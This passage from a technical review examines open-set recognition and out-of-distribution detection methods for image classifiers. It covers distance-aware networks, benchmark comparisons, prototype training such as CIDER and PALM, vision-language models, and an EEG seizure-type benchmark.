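DUQ and SNGP improved on the ordinary network by less than a point. This may be partly because SNGP approximates the Gaussian process with a finite number of random features, and its uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even where there is no data. In a one-dimensional example, the uncertainty in such a region was large with a thousand training points and very small with a million.

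The paper's largest improvements were for two older forms of deep kernel learning. With the distance constraint added, AUROC rose from 49.8 to 95.9 percent for one and from 87.6 to 95.8 percent for the other. But the unconstrained versions used a VGG-19 network and the constrained ones a Wide ResNet, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the constraint. The ordinary Wide ResNet in the table reached 93.2 percent without it.

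DUE's constraint also sets no lower limit on distances. Its spectral normalization lets each layer stretch distances by a factor of up to 3, but the argument for residual blocks requires a factor below 1. The limit of 3 was the lowest setting that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. According to the DUE paper, the layers that reduce image resolution also break the condition. DUE does extend the normalization to the batch normalization layers, which SNGP leaves unconstrained and which can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained networks.

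Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested DUQ, SNGP, DDU and related methods in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, including how sensitive each was to the strength of its constraint. The methods detected unfamiliar data well, but for some kinds of constraint, strength correlated only weakly with detection performance. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these methods work because they preserve distances.

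The same study found that the uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated when familiar data changed gradually, such as through image corruptions or changing conditions in simulated driving scenes. They often did not reflect how accurate the network still was. An open-set recogniser that relies on these estimates could reject altered images of known classes that it would have labelled correctly.

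Postels and colleagues also describe methods that try to prevent collapse by retaining information about the input. One trains the network to reconstruct the image from its features, and another uses invertible layers, which cannot lose information. But retaining information doesn't preserve distances. For example, a network that outputs $x_1$ and $x_2/1{,}000{,}000$ is invertible, yet an accepted region one unit wide in its feature space stretches a million units along $x_2$ in the input space.

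DUQ's gradient penalty may also make it harder to train. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), DUQ initially failed to train to a reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a larger network, so the researchers, who suspected the penalty, replaced it with spectral normalization. With this change, DUQ had an average AUROC of 88.7 percent when house numbers were the unfamiliar data, close to DDU's 89.6, but its results varied about four times as much. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, still treats the two-sided condition as important for good uncertainty estimates.

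### Pretrained features

Boult and colleagues concluded in their 2019 survey that open-set recognition was still unsolved for deep networks. Engineers can now start from networks pretrained on very large and varied image collections. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, this should help as the 80 additional classes did, because the network already has features for many objects outside the engineer's list of classes. Pretraining also changes what "unseen" means, since a class with no labelled examples in the engineer's training set may have appeared many times in the pretraining images.

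Recent results still depend heavily on how similar the unseen classes are to the known ones. Even with Müller and Hein's length correction, a transformer accepted far more images from classes similar to ImageNet's than images of wild species.

Pretraining hasn't removed feature collapse either. Gupta and colleagues' nearly blank images were about as close to a chosen DINOv3 prototype as real photographs of the class were, so a distance threshold that accepts most of the photographs would also accept many of the nearly blank images.

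## What benchmark comparisons show

Most published AUROC figures for open-set methods come from the six standard tests, which Neal and colleagues assembled in 2018 from small collections such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. In each test, researchers hold out some classes and average the results over five random choices of known classes. The *OpenOOD* suite also has a test with 50 known and 50 unseen classes from CIFAR-100.

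Five choices of unseen classes are few, since there are 210 ways to pick four classes out of ten. A network trained only on vehicles may reject bees and porcupines by their colours and textures, without having learned what makes something a vehicle. Papers usually tune the training of new methods carefully, but the softmax figures used for comparison often date from 2018.

Research on out-of-distribution detection has similar problems. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the test set-ups of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of data. Researchers had also tuned some earlier methods on the test images. In the first version of OpenOOD, the extra training images and the out-of-distribution test images shared some classes, so detecting those classes was ordinary supervised learning.

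### A well-trained softmax network

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze and colleagues asked whether specialised methods still outperform an ordinary classifier trained equally well. They first trained a softmax network and two versions of ARPL, the reciprocal-point method, on the standard tests. The correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, but part of this reflects differences between the datasets, since digits are easier than TinyImageNet on both measures.

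On ImageNet, where every network had the same 1,000 known classes, the correlation across several network families was 0.63 for an easy set of unseen classes and 0.88 for a hard one. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both sets. A vision transformer did not fit the trend, but its pretraining data had included the supposedly unseen classes.

Vaze and colleagues offer an explanation based on calibration. When a calibrated classifier is 80 percent confident, it is correct 80 percent of the time. With unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest for a calibrated classifier, so they expect a network with fewer test errors to have more reliable confidence. They then expect its low confidence to be a better sign that an input belongs to an unseen class. This last step doesn't follow, because calibration concerns only inputs from known classes. A perfectly calibrated digit classifier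 could still assign a probability of 0.96 to the letter q being a 9.

They then retrained the softmax network with the same architecture, but for longer and with more varied training images, a better learning-rate schedule, and label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the right label slightly below 1. They improved ARPL's training in similar ways. The table gives AUROC in percent. The results for OpenHybrid, a generative method that fits a normalizing flow to the classifier's features, are the published ones.

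| Benchmark | Softmax, 2018 | Softmax, retrained | Largest logit, retrained | ARPL with generated images, retrained | OpenHybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| House numbers | 88.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 95.0 |
| 4 CIFAR-10 classes known, 10 unseen | 81.6 | 95.6 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 96.2 |
| 4 CIFAR-10 classes known, 50 unseen | 80.5 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 95.5 |
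| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 79.3 |
| Average | 79.0 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 94.5 | 93.4 |

Better training raised the softmax network's average by 13.9 points, and using the largest logit instead of the top probability added another 1.7. With comparable training, the reciprocal points gave no overall advantage. The comparison with OpenHybrid is less even because its published version made more than ten times as many passes through the data. OpenHybrid did much worse when Vaze and colleagues trained it on their shorter schedule.

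They also built harder tests, the Semantic Shift Benchmark. For birds, they compared species by 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and put the unseen species most similar to known ones in the hard group. For ImageNet, they measured the distance between classes in its category tree. The table gives AUROC in percent for ResNet-50 networks.

| Known data | Largest logit, easy | ARPL, easy | Largest logit, hard | ARPL, hard |
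|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 88.3 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 75.5 |
| Aircraft models | 90.7 | 87.0 | 82.3 | 77.7 |
| ImageNet | 78.7 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 74.0 |

ARPL was slightly better on ImageNet and clearly worse on birds and aircraft. Both methods lost 5 to 10 points on the hard classes. The number of unseen classes mattered much less. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 on ImageNet lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, although it raises openness from 18 to 59 percent by Geng and colleagues' formula.

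### What accuracy leaves unexplained

A classifier's accuracy can rise while its detection of unfamiliar images gets worse. Wang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Accuracy rose from 95.5 to 95.8 percent, but when the largest logit was used to detect images from unfamiliar collections, average AUROC fell from 94.4 to 86.6 percent. They suggest that Mixup lowers the largest logits by dividing confidence between two classes. On the open-set splits, AUROC barely changed, from 90.3 to 90.7 percent.

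Accuracy also cannot explain differences between scores computed from the same network. Zhang and colleagues applied about 20 scores to a ResNet-50 that was 76.2 percent accurate on ImageNet. On the harder unfamiliar images, the scores' AUROC ranged from 50 to 78 percent. Two transformers that were more than 81 percent accurate showed no clear advantage over the ResNet. Wang and colleagues report that higher accuracy was associated with worse detection on large datasets.

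Better training may improve both accuracy and the detection of unknown classes by giving the network more informative features, as the familiarity hypothesis would predict. If so, accuracy is a useful sign of good features, but raising it without improving the features would not necessarily improve detection.

### Prototypes on a sphere

The best evidence in favour of prototypes comes from methods that use them to shape the features during training. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, introduced one called CIDER. It scales a projection of each feature vector to length 1, which places every image on a sphere. Each class has a prototype $\mu_c$, a running average of its images' vectors, also scaled to length 1. For an image of class $y$ with vector $z$, the first part of the loss is

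$$-\log \frac{e^{z\cdot\mu_y/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z\cdot\mu_k/\tau}}$$

where the constant $\tau$ is 0.1. On a sphere, $\|z-\mu\|^2 = 2 - 2\,z\cdot\mu$, so this is the same as Yang and colleagues' distance-based cross-entropy with $\gamma = 1/(2\tau)$. The second part, called the dispersion loss, pushes the prototypes apart:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \log\left(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne c} e^{\mu_c\cdot\mu_k/\tau}\right)$$

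For two classes, this is 0 when the prototypes are at right angles and $-10$ when they point in opposite directions. Ming and colleagues reason that unseen images fall between the known classes, as a fox might fall between cats and dogs, so a wider gap between classes should make those images easier to detect.

CIDER decides whether to reject an image by measuring the distance from that image to its $k$-th nearest training example, without using the prototypes. This makes it possible to separate the effect of training from that of the score. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of known ones. All the networks are ResNet-34s trained on CIFAR-100. Contrastive training, the main alternative, pulls together images of the same class and pushes apart images of different classes, without prototypes.

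| Training | Mahalanobis score | Nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 67.2 | 60.2 |
| CIDER | 44.4 | 46.9 |

Changing the training lowered the share of inputs accepted by 13 to 23 percentage points, while changing the score changed it by 3 to 7 points. Since the architecture stayed the same, the improvement must come from the training.

CIDER's gain doesn't seem to come from its prototypes alone. Without the dispersion loss, its average AUROC was 85.7 percent, slightly below the 86.1 percent for contrastive training with the same scoring method. Adding the dispersion loss raised it to 87.7 percent, with almost no change in accuracy on known classes. The effect varied a lot, even between two collections of scenes. AUROC rose from 85.8 to 96.3 percent on LSUN but fell from 79.6 to 73.4 percent on Places365, where an ordinary softmax network did slightly better, at 74.2 percent.

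None of these five unfamiliar collections has the same style as CIFAR-100, but Ming and colleagues also examined the features of CIFAR-100 images in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The average angle between class prototypes in these networks was 67 degrees after ordinary training and 88 degrees with CIDER, close to the 96 degrees of a regular simplex with ten corners. They also measured how much farther unfamiliar images lie from their nearest prototype than known images do. With CIDER, this difference grew from 7 to 31 degrees for CIFAR-100 images and from 15 to 48 degrees for LSUN scenes. CIDER therefore also helped with unseen classes in a familiar style, though they remained closer to the known classes than the scenes did.

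Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that one prototype is too few for a varied class. Photographs of a car from the front and from the side may look very different, and forcing both towards one point can leave a loose cluster. Their method, PALM, gives each class several prototypes $p_k$ and models its density on the sphere as

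$$p(z) \propto \sum_k w_k\, e^{\kappa\, p_k\cdot z}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of prototype $k$ for that image, and $\kappa$ sets how tightly images cluster. During training, PALM assigns each image mainly to the prototypes nearest to it. A second loss pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

With CIFAR-100 as the known data, PALM reached an average AUROC of 93.8 percent, compared with CIDER's published 87.7 percent, though differences in training and scoring may explain part of the gap. PALM also applies a standard distance score to the trained features, so its result, like CIDER's, supports using prototypes in training but does not show that rejecting inputs beyond a set distance from a prototype works well. In Sharma and Mourya's 2026 experiments on simplexes, which used no dispersion loss, prototype training improved the nearest-neighbour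 score much less.

### Rankings on larger collections

Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods under common conditions, with separate images for choosing settings. They also gave open space risk a new definition. If $f(x)$ is 1 for accepted inputs and 0 for rejected ones, and $p_{\text{known}}$ and $p_{\text{unseen}}$ are the densities of known and unseen inputs, then

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int f(x)\, p_{\text{unseen}}(x)\,dx}{\int f(x)\, p_{\text{unseen}}(x)\,dx + \int f(x)\, p_{\text{known}}(x)\,dx}$$

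Open space risk can be measured as the fraction of accepted inputs that are unseen, assuming known and unseen inputs are equally common. A system that accepts 95 percent of known inputs and 60 percent of unseen ones has a risk of 0.39. Unlike a ratio of volumes, this fraction does not depend on how the engineer measures the features. But calculating it requires the distribution of unseen inputs, which an engineer can only approximate with test data. Zhang and colleagues report AUROC instead.

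The table gives some of their results, in percent. "Near" unfamiliar images are the harder ones. For CIFAR-10, they come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues chose the two collections on which existing detectors did worst. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing a score from the logits.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
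|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Largest logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| OpenMax | 87.6 | 89.6 | 74.8 | 89.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| ARPL | 87.4 | 89.3 | 76.3 | 85.5 |
| CIDER | 90.7 | 94.7 | 69.0 | 92.2 |

No method was best on every dataset. ASH was the best on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. CIDER and the nearest-neighbour method use the same kind of score, so comparing them isolates the effect of CIDER's training. On CIFAR-10, the training made almost no difference on near images and added 1.7 points on far ones. On ImageNet, it added 2 points on far images but lost 2 on near ones, leaving CIDER 7 points behind the top softmax probability. CIDER's advantage was therefore limited to far images, which are the poorer guide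 to open-set recognition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that specialised training may need larger models or longer schedules on ImageNet.

Varying the training images helped more than most specialised losses did. AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each training image, raised ASH's result on images similar to ImageNet's from 78.2 to 82.2 percent, the best in the comparison.

Another test added known classes in unfamiliar forms, such as blurred photographs and drawings, which a system should accept. This lowered the AUROC of most methods by more than 10 points when the unknown images were similar to ImageNet's. The AUROC of the top softmax probability fell from 76.0 to 60.8 percent. Many detectors evidently respond to style as well as class, and would reject a blurred photograph of a dog as unknown.

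Wang and colleagues found the clearest reversal with outlier exposure, which trains on extra unfamiliar images. On the small open-set tests, it raised average AUROC from 90.3 to 93.6 percent with the largest logit as the score, although it did slightly worse than ordinary training on the TinyImageNet test. With ResNet-50 networks on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, ordinary training averaged 84.1 percent, ARPL with generated images 82.1, and outlier exposure 80.8 or 71.1, depending on the extra images.

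Outlier exposure did well on small tests because its 300,000 extra images resembled the test images. Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the features of the two sets and found that detection worsened as that distance grew. The unseen classes in a large benchmark are so varied that it is hard to find extra images that resemble them all.

### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

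Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores and larger models cannot fix the underlying problem. Training a network to distinguish cars from lorries does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. A distance score tests whether the features are unusual, and a logit score tests whether the label is uncertain, but neither property is the same as coming from an unseen class.

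In one example, a ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and lorries mapped dogs to much the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis score then distinguished dogs from known images with an AUROC of only 53.7 percent.

To estimate how common such overlap is, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet networks to separate known images from unseen ones. This "oracle" was trained on examples of the unseen data, which no real detector has, yet it still made errors on the harder collections. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling these errors irreducible for any method that uses the features. If unseen features surrounded a known class, for example, a distance limit could separate them where the oracle failed.

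In a second experiment, on unhelpful features, Li and colleagues reduced the feature set to between 32 and 256 combinations, choosing the number that worked best on the unseen images. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the combinations that helped with one unseen collection made detection worse on others.

Logit scores fail differently, because they do not reliably separate ambiguous images from novel ones. ImageNet photographs that show several kinds of object often get low confidence, and logit scores distinguished them from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 60 percent. Striped textures, by contrast, got as much confidence as known images.

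The language results are less convincing. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95 percent of examples from SNLI, a different dataset. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so an open-set recogniser should accept its examples.

Li and colleagues also tested the usual fixes. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unknown" class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters or mice. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on known classes in unfamiliar styles by more than 10 percent. Bayesian methods became less useful as the training set grew, because more data make the network more certain of its weights without adding information about unseen classes.

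Among generative models, a worse density model can be a better detector, as a simple example shows. Suppose known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unseen inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The correct density ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model whose mean is far too low ranks smaller numbers as more familiar, which gives 0.92. It does better only because its mean happens to be shifted away from the unseen inputs. For unseen inputs expected around $-2$, the mean would have to be too high instead.

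The critique shows that no score computed from known classes alone can guarantee detection of unseen classes, but such scores can still be useful. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, several had an AUROC above 90 percent on far images. The familiarity hypothesis offers one explanation for this. Müller and Hein's length correction also shows that better modelling of the known data can improve the Mahalanobis score without examples of unseen classes. Li and colleagues themselves recommend pretraining on many classes as an aid.

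### Class names as prototypes

Vision-language models such as CLIP can classify images without labelled training images from the engineer. The engineer writes a list of class names, and the model turns each name into a vector that serves as the prototype for that class. The model then labels an image with the name whose vector is closest in angle to the image's own vector.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, point out that a vision-language model still has unseen classes, because it chooses from a finite list of names even though it has learned from a huge range of internet images. Suppose the list contains only "cat" and "dog", and an image of a fox has a cosine similarity of 0.22 to "cat" and 0.24 to "dog". If the model multiplies similarities by 100 before applying softmax, "dog" gets a probability of 88 percent, even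 though the model may well represent foxes accurately.

Miller and colleagues tested image classifiers and object detectors and found that they often mislabelled objects missing from the list of names they were given. Thresholds that kept most of the listed objects let through many wrong labels, while thresholds strict enough to avoid wrong labels also rejected many listed objects. Adding more and more names worsened both the recognition of listed objects and the rejection of unlisted ones. Geometry helps explain why rejection got worse. If a system accepts every image whose similarity to at least one name exceeds a fixed threshold, a new name can enlarge the accepted region but never shrink it.

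They also tried adding vectors that stand for "none of these", which can take up some of the space between names. These vectors again act as an extra "unknown" class, so their success should depend on whether they lie near the objects that turn up later.

Pretraining helps, though less when the unfamiliar classes resemble the training classes. Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP, using only class names, with an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same size. CLIP was much better at detecting images from very different classes, but its results were mixed for similar ones. A linear classifier trained on features from DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3, did better than the ordinary classifier on both.

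Li and colleagues' 2025 tests, which included a much larger DINOv2 model, gave similar results. Even with that model's features, the oracle fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on unseen classes similar to ImageNet's, and the best real detector did worse still. Larger models closed this gap only slowly.

### Seizure types in brain recordings

Nearly all of this evidence comes from photographs. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues, 2026) tested open-set methods on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. It used 11,296 fifteen-second segments from 206 patients. The known classes were the four seizure types with at least 12 patients each, and the unseen classes were four rarer types, including absence and myoclonic seizures.

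Bakhtiarvand and colleagues started from a network pretrained on unlabelled EEGs and trained part of it further on three of the four types. They did this four times, leaving out a different type each time, and used the left-out type as a second test of rejection. Known test segments always came from patients not seen in training, as did segments of the left-out type in the main comparison. They repeated the whole procedure with three different divisions of the patients.

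The table gives the average AUROC in percent. The energy score is a smooth version of the largest logit, computed from all the logits. COSTARR combines the logit with the features, taken both before and after the network multiplies them by the class weights.

| Score | Rare seizure types | Left-out common type |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 66.2 | 54.4 |
| Energy | 64.2 | 58.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.4 | 56.1 |
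| Largest logit | 62.6 | 58.1 |
| COSTARR | 61.2 | 58.2 |
| GHOST | 59.4 | 57.5 |
| Top softmax probability | 55.1 | 56.8 |

The Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score ranked first on the rare types and last on the left-out ones. Its lead over the next scores was no larger than the variation between repetitions, so the ranking is unreliable. Rabinowitz and colleagues designed GHOST partly to treat known classes more evenly, but it did not make rejection significantly more even across patients than the energy score did.

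All of these results are weak for medical use. With a threshold that preserved 95 percent of its closed-set accuracy, the Mahalanobis score still accepted 76 percent of the rare seizures. The closed-set classifier's average accuracy was also low, between 55 and 74 percent depending on which seizure type was left out of training. The networks trained without tonic-clonic seizures had the lowest accuracy and detected the rare types about as well as chance. That fits the link between accuracy and open-set performance, but four sets of networks are too few to confirm it.

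Even the modest success on rare types may partly reflect unfamiliar patients rather than unfamiliar seizures, because patients with rare seizures never appeared in training. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues checked this with left-out seizures from patients whose other seizures were in the training data. For generalized non-specific seizures, the energy score's AUROC was 60 percent for new patients but 51 percent for familiar ones. For focal non-specific seizures, it was 53 percent for both. Some test groups had as few as three patients, so these comparisons are uncertain.

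The classes also add to the difficulty. Doctors use the two "non-specific" labels when a recording lacks clear evidence of a more specific type. These classes are broad and overlap with the others, so a compact region around each one may not exist.
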